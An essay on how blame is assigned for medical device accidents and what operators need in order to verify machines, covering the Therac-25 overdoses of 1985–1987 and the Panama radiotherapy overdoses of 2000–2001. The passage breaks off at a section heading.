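# Operator blame in medical device accidents, and what it takes to make a human operator responsible for verification

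## What it means to make an operator the check on a machine

Hospitals treat patients with machines that somebody has to set up and watch. For example, a nurse programs the pump that delivers a drug, and a radiotherapist starts the beam that irradiates a tumour. When such a machine injures a patient, investigators have to work out how much the operator's actions and the machine's design each contributed. Their conclusion determines what the manufacturer and the hospital change afterwards, and sometimes whether a nurse or a physicist faces prosecution.

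In *The Therac-25* (2017), the engineer Nancy Leveson looks back on a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. She writes that people often blame operators for medical device accidents when the problem lies in the machine's design, and that nobody can make operators responsible for verifying a machine "without providing them with some means of detecting errors".

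### A claim about blame and a rule about design

The two adjacent sentences in Leveson's article need different evidence, though readers easily take them for a single thought. The claim about blame concerns how people explain accidents after the event. Testing it would mean comparing, across a run of accidents, what investigators, employers and courts concluded with what engineers found in the machine. Leveson writes "often" but gives no count. She points to radiotherapy accidents after the Therac-25 in which operators could not see or react to error messages and then took the blame, and she adds that other industries show the same pattern. This is her judgement rather than the result of a survey, but it deserves considerable weight because she has spent thirty years taking part in accident investigations and reading accident reports.

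The rule about verification concerns how to build a system before it hurts anyone, and it could be true even if nobody had ever blamed an operator. The evidence for it is whether people catch machine errors when they have a given display, instrument or amount of time.

Leveson's word "can't" is open to interpretation, because a hospital can write "the nurse shall verify the dose" into a procedure. On a practical reading, the assignment will not work, because the nurse will miss the errors. On a moral reading, the assignment is unfair, because it holds someone responsible for failing at a task they were not equipped to do. Leveson makes the remark under the heading "Lack of defensive design", just after observing that the Therac-25 software had no self-checks and that there were no independent checks on the machine's operation. That context favours the practical reading, but the next sentence,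 about blame, favours the moral one. Few people would dispute that demanding the impossible is unfair, but it is hard to establish what was possible for a particular operator on a particular day.

An investigator who concludes that the operator should have noticed the error has assumed that there was something to notice. Under Leveson's rule, the investigator has to check that assumption by establishing what the screen showed, what else the operator could have measured, and how long she had. If the machine gave no sign of the error and she had no other way to find it, criticizing her for missing it is unjustified. If a clear alarm sounded and she ignored it, the criticism may be justified, even if the rest of the design was poor.

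Later in the same article, Leveson goes further and writes that relying on operators to detect errors and recover before an accident "isn't realistic", "particularly" when they lack support for the task. The word "particularly" implies that even a well-supported operator is a weak defence. Her rule makes a means of detection necessary, but it doesn't follow that a means of detection is enough. A full case for what an operator needs has to address both points.

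A similar rule appears earlier, in the original investigation, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). The hospitals that owned the Therac-25 found its problems and pressed the manufacturer to repair them, and Leveson and Turner concluded that users who take part in safety work need "information and the ability to perform this function". Getting a manufacturer to fix a machine is a different job from catching one bad treatment at the console, but both require much the same things.

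### What a check consists of

The operator is the nurse, radiotherapist, medical physicist or doctor who uses a device on or for a patient. Verification means checking that a machine's output or action is correct before it does harm. Someone who discovers an overdose from the patient's burns has found the error too late to have verified the machine.

A means of detection is whatever lets the operator tell a machine error from normal operation. It consists of information, tools and time. For example, a shopper can verify a supermarket till by adding up the shelf prices and comparing her sum with the total on the screen. The shelf prices are her information, a pencil or phone is her tool, and she needs a minute to do the sum without being rushed. If any of these is missing, the shop can still put up a sign telling customers to check their totals, but the sign will not make the totals more reliable.

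Which figures she adds also matters. If she adds the lines on the receipt, she will catch an error in the till's addition but not a wrong price for coffee, because her own sum includes the same wrong price. An independent check does not rely on the data, display or reasoning under test, so her sum is an independent check of the till's arithmetic but not of its prices. Having a friend add up the same receipt helps only slightly, since both of them start from the same list.

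An interlock is a device, often hardware, that blocks a dangerous action whatever the operator or the software does, so nobody has to notice anything. For example, a switch cuts the power when someone opens a microwave oven. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20, an earlier machine, contained the same software error that they link to deaths on the Therac-25, but that hardware interlocks reduced its consequences. In 2017 Leveson found that engineers in many industries still replace standard hardware interlocks with software or put them under software control.

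Annex I of the European Union's medical device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires manufacturers to reduce risk first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and last through warnings and training. A bare instruction to the operator to check the machine belongs in the last category.

However, a simple interlock can only stop doses that no patient should ever receive. To catch a dose that is routine for one patient but harmful to another, a person or another system has to compare the machine's setting with what the particular patient needs.

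### Three faults that leave different things to detect

Accounts of device accidents tend not to distinguish between three machine faults. A machine may do something other than what the operator told it to do, accept a dangerous instruction, or misreport what it did. The differences matter because a check that exposes one of these faults can miss another.

A machine can depart from its instructions even when the operator has done nothing wrong. *Ambulatory chemotherapy*, a review of cancer treatment through portable infusion pumps, which deliver a drug or fluid into the body at a programmed rate, describes how a software problem can make a pump register the operator's entry incorrectly. For example, the pump might register 10 mL per hour as 100. To catch the error, the operator has to compare what the pump is doing with what she entered, so she needs an accurate reading of what it is doing.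 If the screen shows 100, she can catch the error by checking it again.

Rechecking the screen may not catch a dangerous instruction that the machine has accepted. If a cashier means to type 10 but types 100 and the till accepts it, the entry, the screen and the charge all agree. Likewise, a medical operator who compares the screen with what she typed will only confirm her mistake. She has to compare the instruction with something outside the machine, such as the written prescription or her own sense of a normal dose. If she has misread the prescription, her memory of it will not help either. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on design errors in medical devices and other systems, notes that design errors may induce an operator's mistake, fail to warn of it, or make recovery harder. A machine that accepts a dangerous entry silently has failed to warn the operator. The Therac-25 software also had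 no apparent safety system to stop an operator from entering parameters that would result in excessive radiation, according to a US government memorandum quoted in *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a course page that draws on Leveson's account.

Whether a machine is at fault for carrying out a wrong instruction depends on the instruction. A designer can foresee that nobody will ever want certain values and can make the machine reject them, or at least require confirmation. The manufacturer has a stronger case that the machine was not at fault when the value was plausible but wrong for the particular patient.

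Misreporting is the worst of the three for the operator, as when the receipt shows 10 while the till takes 100 from the shopper's card. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes device use as a loop in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The user perceives information from the device, interprets it, decides and acts, and the device responds and sends back feedback. When that feedback is false, a careful operator can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. On the Therac-25, the radiation sensors saturated under an overdose and indicated a low dose. An infusion pump that fails to signal a blocked tube, another problem on the chemotherapy review's list, also misleads its operator, because the absence of an alarm suggests that the tube is clear.

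To detect a false report from a machine, an operator needs a source independent of its display, such as a separate instrument or the patient. But a patient usually reacts after the dose has been given, just as a shopper's bank statement arrives after the money has gone, so these sources often reveal the error too late to count as verification.

The faults can also combine. Suppose the pump registers 100 mL per hour but still shows 10. A second look at the screen would have caught the pump's misinterpretation if the display had been correct, but here it reassures the nurse. So saying that "the operator could have checked the display" means little unless we know which fault was present.

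### Use error, user error and the case in between

The term "user error" implies that the user is at fault. The newer term, "use error", means an error that occurs while somebody is using a device, without specifying why it happened. The FDA applies the term when the user did something, or failed to do something, in a way the manufacturer did not expect; the result differed from what the user expected; it did or could cause harm; and device failure was not the sole cause. Device failure can still be a partial cause, and the FDA accordingly recognises hazards that involve both use and device failure.

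The definition uses the manufacturer's expectations as its standard, which seems to favour the manufacturer. The FDA offsets this by recognising that use-related hazards can also come from uses the manufacturer could have anticipated but did not consider.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, distinguishes misuse from error by intent. Its usability standard, *Medical devices* (2020), defines "normal use" to include both correct use and use errors, while "abnormal use" is deliberate, such as sabotage or reckless use. A tired nurse who misplaces a decimal point when programming a pump is therefore using it normally, and the manufacturer has to assess the risk of that error during design. Newman (2019), a usability engineer in the device industry, concludes from this that a manufacturer must treat a use error as a defect, like a failed component or a software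 anomaly.

In *A Structured Approach for Investigating the Causes of Medical Device Adverse Events*, Amoore (2014) observed that many investigators look for either a device error or a user error, often without realizing it. A field trial of a cholera detector in Bangladesh still used a similar division. *Usability of Rapid Cholera Detection Device (OmniVis) for Water Quality Workers* defines a user error as improper use that depends on the participant's actions, and a malfunction as a failure independent of them. Over 25 trials, the researchers recorded 70 user errors and 59 malfunctions. The most common user error was trouble powering the device, with 19 instances, while unresponsive switches counted as malfunctions. The researchers also asked whether unique errors arose from perception, thought or action, so they were not simply assigning blame. But under their two main categories, a working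 switch that is awkward to operate would produce only user errors.

The gap comes from what people mean by a malfunction. *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), non-binding guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of European Union member states, defines it as a failure to achieve the performance the manufacturer intended when someone uses the device in line with the information supplied with it. Suppose a pump's keypad puts the decimal point next to the zero, a nurse presses the wrong one, and the pump runs at exactly the rate entered. The pump has performed as intended, so if every accident is classed as either a malfunction or an operator error, this one is classed as the nurse's error.

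The case of the pump with the bad keypad could qualify as an "incident" under European law, which includes "use-error due to ergonomic features" and inadequate information from the manufacturer. Amoore would count poor usability as a device error and keep "operator failure" for acts and omissions that the design does not explain. He still holds operators personally responsible for obtaining the training the manufacturer recommends, and accepts that they make mistakes of their own. People who study hospital software call much of the missing category "technology-induced errors". *A Methodology for Validating Safety Heuristics Using Clinical Simulations* defines these as errors that arise from the design of a technology, from the way an organisation installs and customises it, and from its interaction with new ways of working.

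Even with a better vocabulary, coders can classify the same case differently. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (Jabin, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who enters a drug order into a system whose design and workflow allow duplicate orders. Depending on the scheme, a coder could blame the software's design, the workflow or the doctor's typing, or file the case under medication errors. Jabin argues that "use error" can become a category that places responsibility on the individual, because an action is easier to observe and record than the screen that prompted it. The example is hard to dismiss, but the article is an argument without new data.

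Totals of incidents attributed to user error may be unreliable. *How external and internal resources influence user action*, a study of infusion devices, reports that the British medical devices regulator attributed 21 percent of incidents with such devices to user error, but it also notes that incident reports often lack the detail needed to establish why an error occurred. Amoore had the same difficulty with an anonymous database of 1,404 incidents. He could not identify the cause in over 40 percent of the infusion device cases, and most of the rest were attributed to operator failure. For patient monitors, more than half were attributed to device failure. Nurses may well make more mistakes with pumps than with monitors, since pumps require more programming. But if a report records the wrong rate and omits what the screen looked like, the incident will be attributed to the operator whatever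 the cause, so we cannot tell from these counts whether nurses make more mistakes with pumps or the reports leave out evidence about the device.

Individual cases with a detailed record are therefore better evidence. The cases relevant to Leveson's rule involve radiotherapy machines and their treatment-planning software, infusion pumps, and device records that prosecutors used against nurses. The same problem arises with clinical AI tools, whose output a clinician is supposed to review before it affects a patient's care.

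## Therac-25, 1985–1987: consoles that showed little or no dose

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25 and installed eleven of them, five in the United States and six in Canada. Leveson drew her rule about verification from the six overdoses, which happened at four clinics, so the first question is what the operators there could have detected.

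The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's 1993 paper, which draws on lawsuits, FDA files and correspondence. Regulators cooperated with them, but AECL did not. In *Fatal Dose*, a magazine article based on interviews with hospital physicists, Rose (1994) reports AECL's complaint that the paper was inaccurate in places and gave the company too little credit for its quick response. AECL's spokesman declined to tell her which parts he meant. Rose also notes that Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, which is a reason for some caution about Leveson's judgements of the company but matters less for the facts about the consoles and the software. Much of the Tyler account comes from the operator's sworn testimony, and the explanation of the fault there comes from AECL's description to the FDA.

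### Two beams and one turntable

A medical linear accelerator speeds up electrons and aims them at a tumour. Electrons reach only shallow tissue, so for deeper tumours the machine fires them at a target to produce X-rays. The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays, so a hospital needed only one machine.

The two modes need very different beams. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam by sweeping it across the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter evens out the beam but absorbs most of it, so the machine needs a current about 100 times stronger to deliver a useful dose. If a beam at that current reaches a patient without first passing through the target and the filter, the overdose is enormous.

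A turntable held the equipment for each mode. It had one position for electrons, one for X-rays, and a "field-light" position, in which a mirror and lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. Nobody expected a beam in that position, so it had no ion chamber, the sensor that measures the dose.

Patients were safe only if the turntable's position matched the strength of the beam. On the Therac-25, the same computer moved the turntable and checked its position using signals from three small switches. Older machines of this type used electromechanical interlocks for this check.

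### The blown fuses on the Therac-20

The Therac-20, which AECL had developed with a French company, kept those interlocks and had separate protective circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

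Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, found that the Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. He looked for it after he heard about the accidents in Texas. His centre used a Therac-20 to teach students, and he had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class started, sometimes three times a week, and then not again for months. New students made many mistakes at the console and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses, and traced them to the error that had killed patients on the Therac-25. On his machine, protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

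The comparison is unusually close for an accident history, although the two machines differed in other respects. They shared the flaw, and the Therac-20 in Chicago had the less skilled operators. Students there had been setting off the fault ever since the centre acquired the machine, but it was only a nuisance. The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients, but they also kept anyone from recognising that the software was faulty until people had died on the Therac-25, which lacked them.

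### Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986

A man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth electron treatment after having a tumour removed from his back. He was prescribed 180 rads that day. The rad is an older unit of radiation dose, equal to 0.01 gray. A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads to a small area, while 500 rads to the whole body would kill about half of people.

The clinic had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years, and the operator was experienced and quick. She left the patient face down on the table in the shielded room, shut the door and typed his prescription at the console. She noticed that she had entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients were treated with X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values, which were correct.

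The screen now showed "verified" and "beam ready". The word "verified" did not cover every setting. Operators set some things by hand in the treatment room, such as the field size and the angle of the machine's arm, and the computer compared these with the entries at the console. On a sample screen in Leveson's book *Safeware* (1995), "verified" appears beside six settings of this kind, but not beside the beam type, energy or dose.

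She pressed "B" to turn the beam on. After a moment the machine shut down and the console showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". A sheet on the side of the machine described the code as a "dose input 2" error, and the clinic had no document that explained it further. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. According to *Safeware*, AECL had expected to use these messages only during development.

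The dose display showed 6 monitor units, the machine's measure of radiation delivered, against the 202 the operator had requested, so the patient appeared to have received about 3 percent of his treatment. A serious fault on the Therac-25 caused a "treatment suspend", which required a complete reset. This time the machine had only paused, which allowed the operator to press "P" to proceed, as she normally would. It stopped again with the same code and the same low reading.

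The first beam felt to the patient like an electric shck or hot coffee poured on his back. He knew from his earlier sessions that this was wrong, and he was getting up to find help when the second beam hit him. The operator could normally see him on a video monitor and hear him through an intercom. That day the monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so she didn't know he was hurt until he pounded on the door.

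A doctor saw intense reddening of the man's skin and suspected an electric shock. The hospital physicist found the machine's calibration within specification, and the clinic went on treating patients with it that day. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The man died five months after the treatment.

The hospital was responsible for the broken intercom and the unplugged monitor. Had either been working, it might have spared him the second beam, but it could not have spared him the first. Three weeks later, on 11 April, the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The intercom was working by then. She heard a loud noise and then the patient moaning, and she ran into the room. The patient died on 1 May.

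### The eight-second window

The Therac-25 software ran several tasks at once, and they shared data without proper coordination. When the operator entered the type and energy of the beam, the program stored her choice in a shared variable with two parts. One task used the first part to position the turntable. Another used the second part to look up the beam settings, then took about 8 seconds to set the bending magnets.

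The programmer had intended this second task to check for corrections while it set the magnets, and to start again if it found one. But setting the several magnets involved a series of short delays, and the program stopped checking after the first, so it missed any later correction. When the magnets were ready, the program checked whether the operator had finished entering data, but the variable it used recorded only that the cursor had at some point reached the bottom of the screen. The cursor had reached the bottom before she went back to change the "x".

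As a result, the turntable moved to the electron position, as the corrected entry required, but the beam kept the X-ray settings that the software had read before the correction. The software apparently had no check that compared the turntable position with the beam settings.

The operator had no way to see this. She would have found the correct prescription if she had reread the screen, and the turntable in the correct position for electrons if she had gone in to look. The fault appeared only when someone finished the correction within about 8 seconds, so practiced operators were more likely to trigger it.

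Even an accurate dose display would not have protected the patient from the first beam. The machine had a circuit to stop an excessive beam, but it acted only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, and no operator could have read a number and reacted sooner.

### Yakima, January 1987: a counter that returned to zero

AECL had prepared corrections for the Tyler fault but had not yet installed them everywhere when another patient received an overdose, from a different cause, at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State.

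On 17 January 1987, a man was due to receive 86 rads, including 7 from two short exposures to check his position on film. After those exposures, the operator went into the treatment room and turned the turntable to the field-light position to line up the beam. The operator then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to its treatment position. It is unclear whether he pressed a button in the room or typed the command at the console. The console showed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

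The display showed no dose. After 5 or 6 seconds the machine paused and displayed a message, which the operator recalled may have disappeared quickly. He pressed "P". The machine paused again, with "flatness" displayed as the reason, and he heard the patient say something over the intercom that he could not make out. He went in, and the patient described a burning feeling in his chest. The console still showed only the 7 rads from the films.

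While the Therac-25 was being set up, its software ran a test routine several hundred times. Each run added 1 to a stored number, and the program checked the turntable only if that number was not zero. The number was stored in a single byte, which can hold nothing higher than 255, so every 256th run returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had given his command at one of those moments, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path instead of the X-ray target. AECL corrected this by storing a fixed nonzero number instead of counting.

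Somebody looking at the turntable could have caught this error, but not the one at Tyler. After the accident, AECL told users to check the turntable's position by eye before they turned on the beam. It had given the same instruction in 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and had withdrawn it about three months later, when it believed it had fixed the problem. The check could detect only one of the two known faults, and it relied on a person repeating it at every treatment to find something that almost never happened.

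### What the consoles showed and what the patients received

The doses in the table are estimates made afterwards, mostly by recreating the fault. Leveson and Turner warn that nobody can determine the exact doses, because the number of radiation pulses before the machine shut off varied enormously between clinics' machines.

| Accident | What the console showed | What the patient received | What else the operator could have observed |
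|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, July 1985 | "H-tilt", "no dose" and "treatment pause", on each of five attempts | 13,000–17,000 rads (130–170 gray), as an AECL technician later estimated | The patient described a tingling shock after the treatment; a service technician found nothing wrong with the machine |
| Yakima, December 1985 | No record of an unusual display | No estimate; staff judged it much lower than in 1987 | Striped reddening of the skin, after a treatment |
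| Tyler, March 1986 | "Verified", then "Malfunction 54" and 6 monitor units out of 202 | 16,500–25,000 rads (165–250 gray) in simulations; prescription 180 rads (1.8 gray) | Nothing until the patient reached the door: video unplugged, intercom broken |
| Tyler, April 1986 | "Beam ready", then "Malfunction 54" | Uncertain; AECL measured 25,000 rads (250 gray) when it recreated the fault | A loud noise and moaning over the intercom, once the beam had fired |
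| Yakima, January 1987 | "Beam ready", then no dose, then "flatness" | 8,000–10,000 rads (80–100 gray), from AECL's preliminary measurements; prescription 86 rads (0.86 gray) | The turntable's position, by eye; unclear speech over the intercom after the second beam |

The first of the six accidents took place in June 1985 at the Kennestone centre in Marietta, Georgia. The centre had no record of the treatment data because the printout was switched off. Its physicist later estimated that the patient received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads.

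The low readings probably had two explanations. At Tyler, the concentrated beam overwhelmed the ion chamber, which then gave a low reading. At Yakima in 1987, the turntable was in the field-light position, where there was no ion chamber to measure the dose. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the Hamilton accident had probably happened the same way as Yakima's, which would explain the "no dose" message there. A falsely low reading encourages an operator to continue, since the natural response to an incomplete treatment is to finish it.

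### Why operators pressed "proceed"

The operator's manual did not mention the malfunction codes. The maintenance manual listed them without explaining them, and an FDA reviewer found nothing in either to suggest that a malfunction could endanger a patient. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that stoppages were ordinary and that there were "a lot of them". She said her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she believed an overdose was virtually impossible. *Therac-25 Case Narrative and Teaching Tools*, a set of course materials, says hospitals in general were given this assurance. Leveson and Turner report it only from this operator's testimony, so we can't be sure how widespread such training was.

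A radiotherapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all attributed to underdoses. Rose gives a much smaller figure for Kennestone, up to four error messages a day. The clinics may have differed that much, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

Even the smaller figure would make a pause nearly worthless as a sign of an overdose. As an illustration, assume that a clinic treats patients on 250 days a year for two years and has one overdose in that time. The chance that a given pause signals an overdose is the number of pauses that follow an overdose divided by the number of all pauses. For simplicity, count only the first pause after the overdose:

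- At 4 pauses a day, the clinic has 4 × 250 × 2 = 2,000 pauses, and the chance is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05 percent.
- At 40 pauses a day, it has 20,000 pauses, and the chance is 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 percent. This exaggerates the radiotherapist's report, which concerned only some days.

Suppose also that the operator stopped at every pause and spent 15 minutes getting help. That would take an hour a day at the lower rate and ten hours at the higher one.

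The illustration treats all pauses alike, but they may have differed. AECL's engineers spent a day at Tyler trying to produce a Malfunction 54 and failed, which suggests that this code was much rarer than the others. Its rarity would have been useful to the operator if she had known that the code could mean a large overdose, but its description, "dose input 2", did not indicate that.

Stopping after any unexplained dose error is a sensible policy, and it would have reduced the harm. AECL's measurements for the 1987 accident imply 4,000 to 5,000 rads for each exposure, so the second key press roughly doubled the dose. But the first exposure was already about fifty times the prescription. When operators asked for help, the technician at Hamilton and the physicist at Tyler each examined the machine straight after an overdose and found nothing wrong.

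AECL could have removed the operators' choice to resume treatment after a dose-rate malfunction. In November 1985, after the Hamilton accident, Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked the company to make the machine suspend treatment after any such malfunction, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing "P". AECL kept the pause and reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

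### What AECL told the hospitals

The Kennestone patient told the operator at once that the machine had burned her, and the operator replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the physicist, asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. Nine years later, Still recalled to Rose that after he raised the matter with colleagues and a professional organisation, someone at AECL telephoned to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. AECL declined to be interviewed.

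After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but it suspected one of the switches that reported the turntable's position. It redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a hazard at least 100,000 times less likely. But AECL admitted in its final report to the FDA that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause", so it had no basis for calculating how much safer the repair had made the machine. The letter that four American users received in August 1985 did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

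A woman treated at Yakima in December 1985 developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered the machine as a cause but dismissed it because AECL had just modified it. The physicist later wrote out AECL's claimed improvement as 10,000,000 percent and explained that, because of that figure, the staff had not believed the machine had malfunctioned. They looked for other causes and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not.

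The hospital wrote to AECL anyway. On 24 February 1986 AECL's technical support supervisor replied that the injury could not have come from "any malfunction of the Therac-25 or by any operator error". He gave two pages of technical reasons and said there had apparently been no other instances of similar damage. AECL had known about the Hamilton patient for seven months. Rose suggests that he may have meant only the striped pattern, but the hospital understood him to mean that there had been no other incidents.

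Less than a month later, after the first overdose at Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. According to the Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL's staff also told him they knew of no other overexposure accidents. They suggested an electrical fault instead. An independent engineering firm found none, and the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the second overdose.

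An operator interprets an odd display partly by what she knows of the machine's history. AECL could have warned operators in a letter that patients in Ontario and Georgia had suffered burns after ordinary-looking pauses, giving every operator a reason to stop at the first pause.

### Whether anyone blamed the operators

The 1993 paper does not support the claim, sometimes made, that operators took the blame for the Therac-25 accidents. AECL's letter to Yakima cleared the operator and the machine in the same sentence. As long as the company denied that there had been an overdose, it had nothing to blame an operator for.

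The evidence from the other clinics is similar. At Kennestone, the beam shut off whenever Still altered part of the patient's prescription during tests, and Rose concludes from this that the operator could not have done anything wrong. The patient's lawsuit named the hospital, the manufacturer and a service company. At Yakima in 1987, the operator forgot to remove the film from under the patient, but this mistake helped the investigators, because the hospital's physicist could compare the film with test exposures made in the field-light position. Leveson and Turner complain that most earlier accounts blamed a software error and looked no further. They warn in general terms against attributing accidents to human error, but they describe no employer, court or regulator that held a Therac-25 operator at fault.

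The patients' evidence counted for too little, although they reported burns and shocks immediately and their injuries were the only real sign of how serious the problem was.

AECL did, however, leave some of the work of avoiding the fault to operators. On 15 April 1986, it wrote to all users that they must stop using the cursor-up key for editing, remove the key's cap and tape the switch open. The letter gave no reason, and the FDA objected that it described neither the defect nor the hazard, and that its tone implied that the inconvenience to operators mattered more than disabling the key. Taping the switch open was a crude but useful interlock. But a clinic that had not heard about the overdoses could easily have thought it was optional.

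The Therac-25 accidents therefore strongly support Leveson's rule about verification but provide almost no support for her claim about blame. In 2017, she based that claim on later accidents.

### How the physicist and the operator found the fault

After the second Tyler accident, Hager took the machine out of service and telephoned AECL. Then he and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, tried to reproduce the error. According to Rose, they stayed at the console after everyone else had left for the weekend and repeated the change from "x" to "e" for hours, until Malfunction 54 appeared.

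They worked out that the error depended on the speed of the correction. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to produce the error at will. He then measured a dose of about 804 rads, but realised that his ion chamber had reached its limit, as the machine's had. After adjusting his equipment, he put the dose at over 4,000 rads. An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he couldn't reproduce the fault, and Hager told him he had to type quickly. AECL then reproduced the fault on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

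AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day in March without finding anything. The April investigation succeeded because the operator knew how people actually used the console and a physicist had instruments and a free weekend. Operators can evidently help find a design fault when they have the means and the time, though in this case two patients had already received fatal doses.

### The return of the hardware

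The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective on 2 May 1986 and required AECL to submit a plan to correct it. AECL's first plan relied heavily on software changes but included a circuit to shut off the beam independently. Some hospitals had already added their own safeguards. The Vancouver clinic had installed an interlock, which AECL called redundant. Rose reports that Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto fitted its machine with a monitor before treating any patients with it. The monitor measured each pulse of radiation and cut off any that was excessive.

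The second Yakima accident led the FDA to conclude that software alone could not ensure safe operation. In February 1987, the American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. At a meeting in Toronto in March, the physicists resolved that the machine needed a hardware solution, whatever changes AECL made to the software.

The final plan, of July 1987, included several hardware safeguards. A single-pulse shutdown circuit, independent of the software, would stop the beam after one excessively strong pulse instead of three. An interlock would ensure that the target and the filter were in place whenever the operator selected X-rays. The beam would no longer come on with the turntable in the field-light position or between positions. AECL also added a potentiometer, which measures rotation, to show operators the turntable's exact position. A consultant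 to the Hamilton clinic had recommended one in September 1985, before four of the six accidents.

The plan would also help the operators by making every dose-related interruption suspend the treatment and by replacing the numbered codes with readable messages. These changes addressed the second press of the key, but only the hardware could limit the first exposure. That may be why Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue" in the accidents, despite the attention it has attracted.

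The position signal would have helped at Yakima in 1987 but not at Tyler, where the turntable was in a legitimate position and the beam was wrong for it. The single-pulse circuit did not depend on the cause of the overdose. That autumn David Judd, the physicist at Yakima, and a representative of AECL tested the circuit by trying to cause an accident, with a block of hard plastic in place of a patient. They disconnected the other safety mechanisms one at a time, reactivated the cursor-up key and reloaded the old software, and the circuit still shut off the beam. This was an informal trial on one machine, and Rose is the only source for it.

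## Panama, 2000–2001: planning software that accepted invalid data, and two convictions

Radiotherapy departments use a treatment planning system, software that calculates how long to irradiate a patient and from which directions. Between August 2000 and March 2001, such a system gave physicists at Panama's National Oncology Institute treatment times up to twice as long as they should have been, and 28 patients received overdoses. Unlike the operators of the Therac-25, the physicists could have found the error with a pocket calculator. The case therefore tests Leveson's rule in the opposite situation, where a means of detection existed but nobody used it.

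The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, sent a team of doctors and physicists at the government's request. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) is the fullest account of the software and the doses, but it expressly excludes questions of legal or other responsibility. The main source on the later deaths and the trial is *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (Borrás, 2006). Borrás was the lead medical physicist at the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) and joined the IAEA team in Panama.

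### Five blocks and a limit of four

The institute treated patients with gamma rays from a radioactive cobalt source. Staff put shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue. For a pelvic cancer, they might put one block in each corner of the field, the area the beam covers from one direction. Some women with cervical cancer also needed a fifth block, over the scar from a hysterectomy.

The physicists entered the position of the blocks by tracing their outlines on a tablet. The software, made by Multidata Systems International in St. Louis, had several modes. The mode that calculated the dose at a single point accepted more than four blocks, but the one that also mapped the dose across the body accepted at most four. This became a problem when one of the oncologists asked for dose maps of fields with five blocks.

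At first the physicists left the smallest of the five blocks out of the data they entered into the computer, but still placed it in the beam. They knew that this made the dose a few percent too low, because the software counted scattered radiation from a part of the body that this block shielded. They thought the compromise technically unsatisfactory, and in August 2000 they began to trace all the blocks together as if they were one. This was also quicker, so they did it for patients with four blocks too. Borrás mentions only three patients with five blocks among the 28, which suggests that most of the people injured by the shortcut did not need it.

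### Two loops in the same direction

A physicist traced several blocks as one by following their inner edges all the way round the field and then their outer edges. This made two closed loops, like the inside and outside edges of a picture frame. The direction in which the physicist traced the second loop determined whether the patient received the right dose.

| How the physicist entered the blocks | Treatment time from the software |
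|---|---|
| Each block separately, up to four | Correct |
| Four of five blocks, with the smallest left out | A few percent too short |
| All blocks as one, with the two loops in opposite directions | Roughly correct |
| All blocks as one, with both loops in the same direction | About twice as long as it should be |

The IAEA team reproduced the fault and found that it depended on how the blocks were traced, not on how many there were. A single small block in one corner, which should hardly affect the dose at the centre of the field, caused the same error if the physicist traced it with a double loop in one direction. The software then calculated that only half the true dose would reach a depth of 10 cm, so it doubled the treatment time. Experts from the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, who had visited a month earlier, had suspected that the software was failing to count scattered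 radiation, but they could not fully explain the error.

The software displayed no warning and drew the same diagram of the field for correct and incorrect entries, with every block in its proper place. A physicist who looked at the diagram to check her work would have seen what she had meant to enter.

The invalid data changed the dose map. Borrás prints two maps for one patient, with treatment times of 1.01 and 0.50 minutes, and argues that the physicists would have found the problem sooner if they had noticed the odd shape of the first. The IAEA team thought the difference was less obvious when a plan combined several fields, as the institute's pelvic plans always did. Borrás chose her example as the most illustrative of the 28, so the typical map was probably harder to recognise as wrong.

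### 28 patients or 56

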